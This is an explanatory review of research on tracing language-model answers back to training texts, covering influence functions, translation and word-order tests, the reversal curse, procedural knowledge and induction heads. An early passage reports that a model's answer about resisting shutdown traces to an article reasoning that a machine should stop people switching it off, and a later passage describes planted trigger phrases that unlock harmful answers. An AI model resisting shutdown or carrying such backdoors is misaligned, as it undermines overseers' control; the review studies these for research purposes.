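The case against planning is weaker because it rests on something the researchers did not find. If the answers had come from planning, they would have expected texts about complex plans near the top of the lists, but they saw none. They point out that a model might instead learn to plan from a very large number of texts, each with too small an effect to reach the top, so they call their results "weak evidence" against planning. They prefer imitation because it is the simpler explanation and is enough to account for the answers.

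The uncertainty is greater because the method would probably miss an ability to plan that formed through a large reorganisation early in training, and it cannot show whether fine-tuning changed how the assistant produced these answers.

Some of the texts could also teach more than imitation. The article about the coffee-fetching robot explains that a machine has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it could not then complete its task. A model could learn from this article that AIs in such texts talk about survival, or it could learn the reasoning and apply it to other goals. Either would make the assistant's answer more probable, so the article's high score cannot show which one the model learned.

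## Translation and reversed word order as tests of abstraction

The lists of influential texts for English queries suggest that the largest model relied on shared themes and the smallest on shared words, but someone has to judge whether a text and a query share a theme. Grosse and colleagues also ran two tests that need less judgement. If a model has learned a text's meaning as well as its wording, the text should keep its influence on a query when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. One test translated the query into another language, which changes nearly every word. The other reversed a statement, so that "the first president was George Washington" became "George Washington was the first president", which keeps the words and changes only their order. Influence survived translation better in the larger models, but reversing the order sharply reduced it even in the largest.

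### English texts and translated queries

For each of the four models, the researchers took the ten most influential English texts for two English queries, the shutdown query and the statement about what water is made of. They translated both queries into Korean and Turkish by hand, then calculated how much the same English texts influenced the translations. The influence was close to zero in the 810-million-parameter model and rose gradually through the three larger models.

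The sample is very small, since two queries, two languages and ten texts give only 40 scores per model. The paper shows these scores as shaded squares without numbers, so readers cannot calculate how much of the English influence remained after translation.

Testing each model on its own top ten texts also weakens the result for the shutdown query. The smallest model's texts had only words in common with the query, and translation removes those. The near-zero scores therefore mostly repeat what the English lists had already shown.

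The water query is more informative, because even the smallest model's most influential texts for simple factual queries often state the fact. If an English text that says what water is made of has no influence on the same statement in Korean, the model has not connected the two. But the small model may have learned too little Korean or Turkish to connect the statement with anything. Checking whether Korean texts about water influence the Korean query in that model would be a useful control.

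### Cross-language influence during fine-tuning

Choenni, Garrette and Shutova (2023), in *How do languages influence each other?*, studied more languages and many more examples, but in a model of only one size. They fine-tuned XLM-R base, a model pretrained on text in many languages, on three classification tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, whether two sentences are paraphrases, and whether a product review is positive. Each task had 2,000 training examples in each of five languages. In the inference and paraphrase tasks, the examples in each language were translations of those in the others.

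Their attribution method, TracIn, compares the gradients of a training example and a test example after each pass through the training data and adds up the results, with no curvature term. The researchers scaled the gradients to equal length because a few examples with very large gradients would otherwise have dominated every ranking of influential examples. For each language, they took 25 test examples that the model had classified correctly and studied the 100 most influential training examples for each.

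The researchers also checked the scores by removing the most influential examples for the paraphrase task and retraining the model. Its confidence in the correct answers fell, and the decrease began to level off at about 100 removals.

In the inference and paraphrase tasks, every test language relied most on its own training data, but many of the top 100 examples came from other languages. Korean, which was only in the paraphrase task, was the most isolated. A shortage of data does not seem to explain the sharing. When the researchers doubled the paraphrase data for one language, more than half of its top 100 examples still came from the other four, unless that language was Korean. In the review task, where the texts were not translations of one another, languages relied on their own data about 10 percentage points more.

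The closest parallel to the translation test is a count of how often the influential examples were translations of each other. In the inference task, about 60 per cent of the influential examples from other languages were translations of examples that were influential in the test language. Random picks would match at most about 5 per cent of the time, because the list holds at most 100 of the 2,000 examples in the test language. In the paraphrase task, the share was 43 to 46 per cent for the European languages and 31 per cent for Korean.

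Much of the same content therefore stayed influential in another language, but shared words may explain some of this. European languages share many words, and names often stay the same in translation. One influential pair of paraphrase examples, in English and French, lists the same festival sponsors, including UBS and Heineken. Even among the influential Korean examples, only about 11 per cent were entirely in Korean script. The shutdown query contains no names, so its Korean and Turkish versions are a cleaner test of meaning.

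When Choenni and colleagues also left Korean out of the fine-tuning data for the paraphrase task, only 5 per cent of the most influential examples for Korean test sentences were translations of the Korean examples that had been influential before. When they left out Spanish, the figure was 14 per cent. If the model stored each example's content independently of language, it should have used those translations instead. It still classified 74 per cent of the Korean examples and 81 per cent of the Spanish ones correctly, so it could use other languages' data without relying on the same content.

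No later attribution study seems to have repeated the translation test across model sizes. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) applies attribution to multilingual pretraining, but compares stages of training. It examines how copying a word unchanged competes with translating it when the model should translate. The method, ExPLAIND, divides the loss on a new example among training steps, parameters and training examples. The researchers added simulated parallel text to the training batches and measured its influence on wrongly copied and correctly translated answers.

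*ATLAS* (2025) compares model sizes using a transfer score, which measures how much training on one language improves performance in another. Larger models transferred more between languages. Where training on two languages together harmed the smaller models, it harmed the larger ones less. Model size had a larger effect than the amount of training. These results support the direction of the trend that Grosse and colleagues found, without using influence functions. They do not show what the languages share, which could be grammar or vocabulary as well as meaning.

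### Reversing the order of a statement

The researchers noticed the effect of word order in the texts that most influenced the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington", where only the name counts as the completion. These texts consistently gave the description before the name, even in the larger models, where the wording of the description varied a good deal.

To test this, Grosse and colleagues wrote their own short texts. The influence formula uses only a text's gradient, so it also works for texts outside the training data. They invented facts that no model could have learned already, such as that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and that a substance called gleem is composed of hydrogenium and oxium. The table shows how changes to the text affected its influence on the query about Pfaff.

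| Text whose influence they measured | Influence on the query |
|---|---|
| Description first, then the name, in various wordings | High |
| Description without the name | Near zero |
| Description first, but with a changed meaning | Reduced |
| Unrelated text | Near zero |
| Name first, then the description | Much lower |
| Name first, with the description removed | About the same as with the description |

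The reversed sentence kept some influence, but only because it contained the name. "Zorald Pfaff" on its own raised the probability of "Zorald Pfaff" as much as the full reversed sentence naming him as president. On this measure, the model had learned nothing from the reversed sentence about who was president. The results for gleem and for real facts followed the same pattern.

Word order also mattered in translation. In one query, the prompt is a short English passage about playing frisbee with a dog and the completion is its Mandarin translation. Most of the top 100 texts for this query had English followed by Mandarin. Because the corpus might just contain more translations in this order, the researchers reversed the order within the texts. One of these texts, about a singer's career, scored 0.116 in the largest model with the English first, 0.030 with the Mandarin first, and 0.020 with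 the Mandarin alone. The English therefore added 0.096 when it came first, but only 0.010 when it came second.

The paper reports that reversal reduced influence by at least a factor of ten, although the total score in this example fell only by a factor of about four. The pattern was the same at other model sizes. Larger models did clearly better on the translation test, but they were still sensitive to word order.

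Grosse and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model processes its input and predicts the next words in different layers. Training on "The first President of the United States was George Washington" changes how the lower layers represent the description and how the top layers produce the name. In a sentence that starts with "George Washington", the lower layers represent the name and the top layers produce the description. These layers have separate weights, so a change in how the lower layers represent a name does not directly change how the top layers produce it.

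The researchers did not test this hypothesis. It needs some adjustment to fit their results, because most of the influence on translation queries came from the middle layers, and order still mattered. If the explanation is right, the middle layers must also keep content the model has already processed separate from content it is about to produce. The researchers add that ordinary training might link the two orders in ways that a local estimate cannot detect.

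### The reversal curse

Experiments with real training found the same failure. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". One set of facts always gave the name first, and another always gave the description first. Each set had 30 facts, each worded 30 ways.

The researchers then asked for the name given the description, and for the description given the name. When the training sentences put the description first, GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, gave the correct name from the description 96.7 per cent of the time. When they put the name first, it gave the correct description from the name 50 per cent of the time, partly because a longer phrase is harder to match exactly. When the question reversed the training order, accuracy was 0.1 per cent or lower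 in both cases. The results were similar for a version of GPT-3 with 350 million parameters and for Meta's Llama model with 7 billion. A much larger set of training examples did not help.

Berglund and colleagues also checked whether the model had learned something too weak to appear in its answers. Given a description, the model gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the same training set. This fits the result for Zorald Pfaff, where the reversed sentence made the name more likely in general but did not link it to the office.

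The same failure has been found in pretraining, where a model sees far more text than when it is fine-tuned on a few short facts. Berglund and colleagues cite a study by Allen-Zhu and Li that found it in models trained from scratch on artificial data. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law, the tendency of a few items to be very common and most to be rare. A rare fact may appear in only one order even in a huge corpus.

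A model that has "A is B" in its prompt can work out that B is A, so the failure does not come from an inability to reason about reversed statements. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) describes controlled experiments that separate understanding of inverse relations from the effect of word order, and attributes the failure to word order. When the training data contained both orders, the difference between forward and reverse accuracy almost disappeared.

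*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B does not always produce a statement that follows from the original. For example, "Rome is a city" does not determine which city to name. The main tests avoid this problem because each description was meant to fit only one person and there is only one first president.

How a model is trained seems to matter more than its size. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model that learns to fill in gaps in text, reached about 80 per cent on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. Golovneva and colleagues got much better results on reversal tasks by also training models on text with the word order reversed but names kept intact. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), Ma, Huang and colleagues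 changed the mix of fine-tuning data and raised a 1-billion-parameter model's score from near zero to 50 per cent. None of these methods requires a larger model, and the very large GPT-3 did no better on reversal tasks than its small version.

### How recent models handle reversed questions

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real facts about celebrities. It named their parents in 79 per cent of cases. When the researchers gave it those parents' names and asked for the famous child, it succeeded in 33 per cent of cases, even though they counted an answer as correct if any of ten attempts was right. They consider this result tentative because they did not know what was in GPT-4's training data.

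The gap is smaller in more recent models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They treated a fact as stored if the model could complete it in its original context, then asked about the stored facts in both directions. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5 answered 82.9 per cent of the direct questions and 74 per cent of the reverse ones. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions.

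These figures do not show that the models learned to reverse facts. A fact on Wikipedia usually appears elsewhere too, often in the other order, and a model that has seen both orders does not have to infer one from the other. Testing for reversal requires facts that appear in only one order throughout training, and nobody can guarantee that a fact meets this condition for a commercial model whose training data is secret.

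Reasoning before answering reduced GPT-5's gap from 9 percentage points to 2. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, also found that reasoning helps models recall simple facts that they otherwise almost never produce. One way it helps is by generating related facts that lead the model to the answer. If the model invents one of these facts, a false answer becomes more likely.

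Calderon and colleagues found that the models had no more trouble with reverse questions than with direct ones when given several answers to choose from. They conclude that the models have learned the link in both directions but struggle to recall it in reverse. A simpler explanation is that the options let the model recall the fact in the order it learned it. If a question asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and Oasis is among the options, the model can start from the name and recall where the band first played. Reasoning could help in a similar way, if the model thinks of candidate names and checks each one. In both cases, the model could answer correctly without having learned the reverse link.

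Larger models store more facts but are not necessarily better at retrieving them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not stored fell from 85 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 23 per cent at 27 billion. The share that it had stored but could not reliably recall rose to as much as 40 per cent without reasoning.

Rewording the questions did not cause the same problem. Calderon and colleagues asked each question in two wordings, one close to the Wikipedia text and one more natural, and found no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. The sentences about Zorald Pfaff also kept their influence when reworded, as long as the name came last.

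A model's generalisation can therefore be abstract in one respect and not in another. The 52-billion-parameter model could pass the translation test, at least in part, and still fail the word-order test. The explanation based on layers is consistent with this. In a translated query, the description still comes before the name, so the model can use what it has learned about reading one and predicting the other. Reversing the order puts the name first, so the model has to read what it had learned to predict.

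This may also be why researchers describe the same study differently. Sindlinger and colleagues cite it as evidence that surface features, rather than meaning, drive influence, while Grosse and colleagues emphasise that larger models generalise more abstractly. The word-order results fit the first description better, and the translation results fit the second. The trend towards abstraction applies to changes of wording, style and language, but there is no good evidence that it extends to facts stated in the reverse of the order in which the model learned them.

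## Procedures and facts in later attribution studies

Arithmetic queries can also be changed on the surface, because the same method works for any numbers. The 2023 Anthropic study included only a few of them. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) traced two models' answers to 40 reasoning questions each. Texts that influenced one answer tended to influence others that followed the same procedure, and they rarely contained the answer itself. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) examined facts. It found that the most influential texts often did not state the fact, but texts that did ranked higher by influence in larger models.

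### What it means to share a procedure

One of the questions is (5 − 3) × 12. The model with 7 billion parameters subtracts 3 from 5 to get 2, then multiplies by 12 and answers 24. The training text ranked second for this answer is a worksheet on the order of operations. It includes a worked solution to 4 + (6 − 2)² + 1 that does the bracket first, then the square, then the sum, to get 21.

That solution shows that the bracket comes first and that each result feeds into the next step, which holds whatever the numbers are. The number 24 does not appear in it. A shared procedure is therefore an abstract relation, like a shared theme. A text containing "2 × 12 = 24" would be a surface match, and it would help with this question and few others.

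The worksheet is an imperfect example, because another of its problems contains 5 − 3. But it ranks in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions, which use different numbers. By comparison, a trivia list that gives the height of Mount Everest ranks in the top ten for 4 of 40 factual questions, and it also contains the answer to a second question, about the largest ocean.

### The models, the texts and the questions

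The two models have 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Both are from the AI company Cohere's Command R series and were trained on the same data. Ruis and colleagues scored 5 million texts of 512 tokens each (about 2.5 billion tokens in total), sampled from every part of pretraining without a word filter. Like the Anthropic researchers, they used EK-FAC and treated the attention layers as fixed.

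Each model answered 40 factual questions, half of them wrongly, and 40 reasoning questions. The researchers chose types of reasoning problem that the model solved at least 80 per cent of the time. Both models had the same 20 questions about the slope of a line through two points. The smaller model also had 20 two-step arithmetic problems, and the larger one had 20 linear equations.

Fine-tuned versions of the two models wrote the answers, but the researchers computed the training texts' gradients using the versions before fine-tuning. This setup is closer to the real situation than that of the Anthropic study, where a different, larger model wrote the assistant's answers. To compare answers of different lengths, the researchers divided each score by the information in the answer, measured in nats. An answer with a log-probability of −20 contains 20 nats.

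### Correlations between questions

Each question has a list of 5 million scores, one for each text. The same texts would score high for two slope questions if the model relied on texts about how to calculate slopes, but the two lists would have little in common if it relied on texts about particular numbers. Ruis and colleagues therefore calculated the correlation between the lists.

In the smaller model, the average correlation was 0.32 between pairs of slope questions and 0.06 between pairs of factual questions. In the larger model, the average for factual questions was 0.03.

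Slope questions also look alike, which could explain the correlation without any shared procedure. To check this, the researchers wrote control questions that resemble the real ones but need no reasoning. One, used with the smaller model, states that a line has a slope of −22 and then asks for the slope. Its average correlation with the real slope questions was only 0.05. Some control questions did correlate with each other, up to 0.38, so a modest correlation does not by itself show a shared procedure.

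The table uses a stricter test. It counts the pairs of questions of the same type whose correlation is higher than any between a question of that type and one of another kind. Twenty questions form 190 pairs, and 40 form 780.

| Type of question | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 120 of 190 | 138 of 190 |
| Two-step arithmetic | 84 of 190 | Not tested |
| Linear equations | Not tested | 34 of 190 |
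| Facts | 5 of 780 | None |

Few of the pairs of linear equations pass, and Ruis and colleagues conclude that superficial similarities mainly explain the correlations in that set. The evidence for shared procedures therefore comes from the other three sets of reasoning questions.

Even in those sets, layout accounts for part of the effect. Two slope answers from the larger model that differ only in their numbers have a correlation of 0.89. Two answers from the smaller model reach the same result, −22, but have different line breaks, and their correlation is 0.55. The control questions cannot fully separate layout from procedure, because influence scores count only answer tokens and the control answers lack the worked steps that all the slope answers share. The controls are therefore better evidence against similar questions as the explanation than against similar wording in the solutions.

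### How often the answer appears in the top texts

A model that retrieved its answers from memory should draw on texts that contain them. Ruis and colleagues looked for the answer to each question in its top 500 texts, first by keyword and then with a larger language model, and checked the hits by hand. For reasoning questions, they also counted an answer as present if its steps were spread over several texts.

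For factual questions, they found the answer in the top 500 texts for 55 per cent of the smaller model's questions and 30 per cent of the larger model's. For reasoning questions, they found it twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. (Two out of 40 is 5 per cent, although the paper also gives the share as 7.4 per cent.)

These figures would mean little if the sample contained no answers to the reasoning questions. The researchers searched part of the sample outside the top 500 and found the answer to at least one step for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but a complete answer for only one. Complete answers were so rare that their absence from the top of the lists is weak evidence, but single steps provide better evidence. In a further search for the smaller model, 9 of 43 texts with the answer to a step ranked in the top 0.02 per cent, compared with 35 of 73 texts with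 the answer to a factual question. For the larger model, the counts were 4 of 7 and 15 of 17. Texts with answers still ranked this high less often for reasoning than for facts, but the difference is much smaller than the search of the top 500 suggests.

Ruis and colleagues also consider whether the models do retrieve their solutions, but from rare texts that the sample missed. They think this unlikely because the top texts are clearly relevant and because subtracting and multiplying small numbers is not a rare subject.

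### What differs between the two sizes

In both models, the top texts for slope questions often show how to calculate a slope with a formula or code. One is a JavaScript function that divides the difference between two *y* values by the difference between two *x* values. Code in general was overrepresented among the texts that most raised or lowered the probability of the reasoning answers.

The larger model used these slope texts more consistently. They appeared in its top 100 for all 20 slope questions, and in the smaller model's top 100 for 16 questions. The larger model's 51 appearances came from only 8 different texts, so each text appeared for about six questions on average. The smaller model's 38 appearances came from 18 texts, or about two questions each. This is consistent with the larger model having learned the procedure in a more general form, but it could also happen if the larger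 model laid out its solutions more uniformly, since layout affects the scores.

The lower share of factual answers in the larger model's lists is not good evidence about the effect of model size. The two models had only 16 factual questions in common, and the larger model's questions were more obscure, such as the year in which the Beinecke Library opened.

In both models, reasoning answers usually depended less on individual texts, per nat of information in the answer, than factual answers did, and the gap was wider in the larger model. On the questions that both models had, Ruis and colleagues found that influential texts could have much higher scores in the larger model. Scores in the Anthropic study fell with model size, but they were not divided by the information in the answer. A larger model's answers usually contain fewer nats, so this division raises its scores relative to a smaller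 model's. The two results need not conflict, but they are another reason not to treat falling raw scores as a sign of abstraction.

The two models also ranked the texts very differently. For the 36 questions they shared, the average correlation between their scores was 0.02. The highest was 0.19, for the capital of Belgium, even though both models gave the same answer. Ruis and colleagues connect this to the Anthropic finding that larger models rely on more abstractly related texts, but the low correlation doesn't show which model's top texts are more abstract. Without the same comparison for two models of equal size, it is also hard to tell how much of the difference comes from size and how much from noise in the estimates or chance differences between training runs.

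### Tracing facts with TrackStar

Chang and colleagues trained three models, with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on the same English web text. Their method, TrackStar, searched the whole corpus of 160 billion tokens, whereas earlier studies of models with billions of parameters had scored only a small sample of the training texts.

TrackStar turns each training text and each query into a list of 65,536 numbers:

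$$G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt{V}}$$

The calculation starts from the gradient of the loss, ∇*L*(*z*), with respect to nearly all the model's parameters, including those in the attention layers. Dividing by √*V*, the typical size of each parameter's gradient, stops a few unusually large entries from dominating. The random projection *P* compresses billions of numbers into 65,536 while roughly preserving the angles between gradients. *R* takes the place of the curvature matrix and reduces the weight of directions that many gradients share.

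The researchers calculated *R* partly from training texts and partly from the queries themselves. All queries of one kind have the same template, such as "is located in the following country", and without this correction the top texts would tend to match the template and not the particular fact. The score is then

$$\text{score}(z,q)=\frac{G(z)\cdot G(q)}{\lVert G(z)\rVert\,\lVert G(q)\rVert}$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, so a long text with a large gradient does not score higher because of its size. A cosine can rank texts, but unlike EK-FAC scores, it does not estimate a change in log-probability. The compressed gradients for the full corpus take up 87 terabytes, but the researchers need to calculate them only once for each model.

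### Stating a fact and making it more probable

The queries were 5,415 facts, each with a prompt such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:" and the correct completion. Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with two search methods that don't use the model that learned the facts. BM25 is a word search closely related to TF-IDF, and Gecko is a separate model that compares the meanings of texts.

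The researchers judged each method in two ways. They had a language model check whether the retrieved texts stated the fact. They also measured each text's effect on the 8-billion-parameter model by giving the finished model one more training step on that text alone and recording the change in the probability of the correct answer. The last column of the table averages this change over the top ten texts for each fact.

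| Method | Facts with a text that states them in the top ten | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

Word search is good at finding statements of a fact because they almost have to name the two things the fact connects. Names are usually rare words, which BM25, like TF-IDF, weights heavily. BM25 scores also don't depend on whether the model has anything left to learn from the text. If a model has already learned that Munich is in Germany, another sentence stating this produces a small gradient. Chang and colleagues suggest that this may be partly why TrackStar found fewer statements of the most common facts than of moderately common ones.

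The texts that TrackStar found had a larger effect on the model even though fewer of them stated the fact. Poor results from the word search do not alone explain the gap. In a separate test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, the researchers had a list of the sentences that state each fact. Training on those sentences raised the answer's probability by 0.52 per cent, compared with 0.90 per cent for TrackStar's choices. Like an influence score, this is a local result about the finished model.

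Many of the influential texts that did not state the fact supported the answer in another way. For the fact that Disneyland is named after Walt Disney, the top text says Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw, which is the same kind of relation expressed in the same phrase. For the fact that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top text is about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California who writes about Ethiopia. The model may be predicting the city from the first name. For the native language of the Dutch poet Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top text says he was born in Amsterdam, from which the model could infer the answer.

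Shared words and shared themes are hard to separate in these examples. The text about Gerlaw City matches both a phrase and a relation, and the one about the professor shares a name that gives information about nationality. Overall, 62 per cent of the top texts contained at least part of the answer, so some may simply make the model more likely to produce that answer whatever the question.

### Facts and model size

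The rank of the first text that stated the fact improved with both model size and the amount of training. Chang and colleagues plot this result for the Wikipedia sentences but give no numbers for the smaller models. They suggest that more capable models rely more on texts that actually state a fact.

The larger models' greater knowledge of facts does not seem to explain the trend. The smallest model completed 16.3 per cent of the full set of factual prompts correctly, and the largest 32.4 per cent. But for the largest model, TrackStar found statements of the facts the model got wrong slightly more easily than statements of those it got right. The compression of the gradients does not explain the trend either. At 65,536 numbers per text, results for the two smaller models had begun to level off, but those for the largest were still improving, so its result is probably an underestimate.

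This trend is harder to classify than the one in the Anthropic study. A text that states a fact is closer in meaning to the query than a text that shares only a name or a phrase, and it also tends to share more words with the query. For facts, the larger models moved towards such texts, which is a gain in relevance but not clearly one in abstraction. The Anthropic researchers saw no clear contrast between model sizes on simple facts, but they had only seven such queries.

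The improvement during training also suggests that size may not be the underlying cause. Larger models learn more from the same data, so the effect of size could partly come from how much they have learned.

### Repetitive texts and induction heads

Influence functions can also trace a single part of a model instead of an answer. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) applied them to attention heads, the components of the attention layers. They mainly studied induction heads, which continue a pattern by copying what followed it earlier. If "Zorald Pfaff" appears in a text and "Zorald" comes up again, an induction head raises the probability of "Pfaff".

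The researchers replaced the log-probability of a completion with a measure of how well a head does this, and used only the gradients of that head's parameters. The highest-scoring texts were very repetitive. They included XML (a markup language in which the same tags recur), mathematical documents in LaTeX, computer code, database records, and a meaningless string of four letters repeated over and over.

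Chen and colleagues tested these scores by retraining four small models, with 14 million to 160 million parameters, over the period in which the heads normally form. When they removed the highest-scoring texts, at most 10 per cent of the total, induction heads formed later or more weakly. Repeating those texts made the heads form sooner, while removing or repeating random texts had little effect. All the models ended up with heads of similar strength, and the heads still developed to some extent when the researchers excluded 95 per cent of the texts in that period. The repetitive texts therefore affected how quickly the heads formed more than how strong they finally became.

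What a model can learn from such a text applies to any content, though a reader who saw it at the top of a list would probably call it noise or a surface match. A file of repeated XML tags can help a model predict a politician's name that recurs in a news story, even if the two texts share no theme or words. Their relation is abstract in the sense that it survives any change of wording. Chen and colleagues also found that strengthening induction heads improved the models' general ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later ones, and that weakening them reduced it.

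A text's appearance is therefore an unreliable guide to what a model learns from it. For the paperclips query, the smallest Anthropic model's top-ranked text was the word "paper" repeated. That text shares a word with the query, but the repetition itself might also have had an effect. The Anthropic study left out the attention layers, so it could not have detected an effect through induction heads. TrackStar includes those layers and also ranked some long, repetitive passages highly, but Chang and colleagues regard these mostly as noise.

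*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues that a readable description of an influential text is only a hypothesis, because shared words, structure and source can all produce the same score. It cites work by Coalson and colleagues on toxic output from a 160-million-parameter model. The scores for whole texts mixed the effects of common function words, isolated unusual tokens in harmless texts, and toxic passages. Removing the highest-scoring 10 per cent of texts reduced toxicity by at most 10 per cent, but separating these effects allowed a much larger reduction.

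For induction heads, the useful texts seem to be similar across model sizes. Chen and colleagues generated artificial texts from patterns they found with their smallest model, and adding these texts to the training data strengthened the heads at all four sizes, by 10 to 16 per cent. In the 160-million-parameter model, these texts worked better than texts based on that model's own results. This differs from the near-zero correlation between the two Cohere models, but all four of Chen's models are smaller than the smallest in the Anthropic study. Chen's group also traced influential texts in models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, without retraining them.

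### The studies by model size

The four studies address different questions about model size, so their results cannot be combined into a single curve. Only the Anthropic study compares how abstractly the top texts relate to a wide range of queries, and its 52-billion-parameter model is the largest in the table. Ruis and colleagues tested no model small enough to show the word matching that was clear at 810 million parameters. Their results support the idea that models with billions of parameters can learn procedures from texts that use different numbers, but provide less evidence about how that ability grows with model size.

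| Study | Model sizes (parameters) | Kind of query | Evidence on scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion, 52 billion | Facts, quotations, arithmetic, code, translation, conversations with an assistant | Top texts mostly share words with the query in the smallest model and themes in the largest; influence across languages grows with size |
| Ruis and colleagues | 7 billion, 35 billion | Arithmetic, slopes, linear equations, facts | Shared procedures at both sizes; in the larger model, fewer slope texts serve more questions |
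| Chang and colleagues | 154 million, 1 billion, 8 billion | Facts | Texts that state the fact rank higher with more parameters and more training |
| Chen and colleagues | 14 million to 160 million with retraining; 1 billion and 7 billion without | Behaviour of single attention heads | Similar repetitive texts speed up induction heads at all four retrained sizes |

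## Whether the trend lies in the models or in the method

Influence scores could mislead in two ways. The highest-scoring texts might have had little effect on the model's answer. Or the highest-scoring texts might be relevant at every model size, but the scores might change between small and large models for reasons unrelated to how the models generalise. Experiments that retrain models on altered data have begun to address the first problem, with moderately reassuring results. The second is harder to settle, and most of the evidence on it is indirect.

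### Early doubts about influence functions

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu et al., 2021) compared influence estimates for several kinds of neural network with the results of retraining. The estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. This is a problem for comparing models of different sizes, because larger language models usually have more layers. Grosse and colleagues avoided this problem by checking their scores against a small change to the finished model instead of against retraining.

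Li and colleagues tested influence functions on tasks where they thought they knew which training examples should matter. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral. In one task, they mixed 20 harmful examples with harmless ones and looked for the source of the model's harmful answers. In the classification tasks, they expected the source to be any training example of the same class, such as a sentence expressing the same emotion. In the last task, they planted trigger phrases that unlock harmful answers and expected the source to be an example with the same trigger.

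The table shows how often the top-ranked example was of the expected kind. The ranges cover both models, and those in the middle column also cover three gradient-based methods. The last column is for a simpler method that compares the model's internal representations of two texts.

| Task | Influence methods | Similarity of representations |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 50% of the data | 82.5–95% | 97.5–100% |
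| Harmful examples, 25% of the data | 7.5–52.5% | 97.5–98.3% |
| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 0.1–21.2% | 96–97.7% |
| Emotions, 5 classes | 26.7–43.8% | 88.5–92.2% |
| Grammatical changes, 10 classes | 14–54.1% | 100% |
| Arithmetic problems, 10 classes | 94–99% | 100% |
| One trigger phrase | 72–82% | 100% |
| Five trigger phrases | 16.3–42.6% | 95.7–100% |

Li and colleagues blame approximation error, unfinished training and the definition of influence itself. They argue that in large models the damping constant can outweigh the measured curvature, so the curvature term multiplies almost every direction by the same number and hardly affects the ranking. They also found that accuracy was unstable during fine-tuning, so it is unclear when to calculate the scores. Third, they argue that a change in parameters need not match a change in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless data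 moved its parameters about as far as fine-tuning it on harmful data. Yet the share of harmful prompts it complied with stayed below 1 per cent after the harmless data and rose to 91 per cent after the harmful data.

This last argument is the weakest. An influence score is the parameters' movement multiplied by the query gradient, so two movements of equal length can have very different scores if their directions differ.

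The results are also narrower than the paper's title suggests. The tests did not include EK-FAC, and they covered fine-tuning of a small set of added parameters, not pretraining. They also counted an example as correct if it was of the expected kind, whether or not it had affected the answer. Li and colleagues partly addressed this last problem by fine-tuning new models on the examples each method had selected. For emotions and grammatical changes, the examples chosen by similarity of representations produced better models, so the influence methods seem to have missed useful data.

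### Removing a property and retraining

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions could find training sentences that retraining had already confirmed to affect the model. To identify those sentences, they chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and trained one model on the full data and another on the data without any sentence that had the property. If only the first model preferred a correct sentence to an incorrect one, they took the removed sentences to be the source of that preference.

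The study covered four constructions and a set of facts, using 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of training data. The table gives the K-FAC results for the largest amount of data. Guessing would be 50 per cent accurate. The last column shows how many of the ten highest-ranked texts had the property, on average.

| Construction | Correct and incorrect example | Accuracy, full data | Accuracy after removal | Top ten with the property |
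|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| Words like "anymore" that need a negative or similar context | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86% | 54% | 51% |
| Word order after "which" | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% | 50% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75% | 49.9% | 30% |

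For facts, such as which city is the capital of Poland, at most 35 per cent of the top ten texts mentioned both things that the fact connects. In a model trained on Wikipedia, the figure was at most 26 per cent.

These percentages are far from perfect but well above chance, at least for facts. The researchers removed only 0.6 per cent of the sentences in the 5.6-billion-token corpus to cover all the facts the model had learned, so a random sentence would almost never have been a hit for a particular fact.

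Word search (BM25) did better than K-FAC on one construction, reflexives. It found sentences with reflexives every time, because the two sentences in each pair differ only in the pronoun, while K-FAC found them 30 per cent of the time. Since these sentences were easy to find, K-FAC's lower score means that the model's gradients linked the pronoun to many other kinds of sentence.

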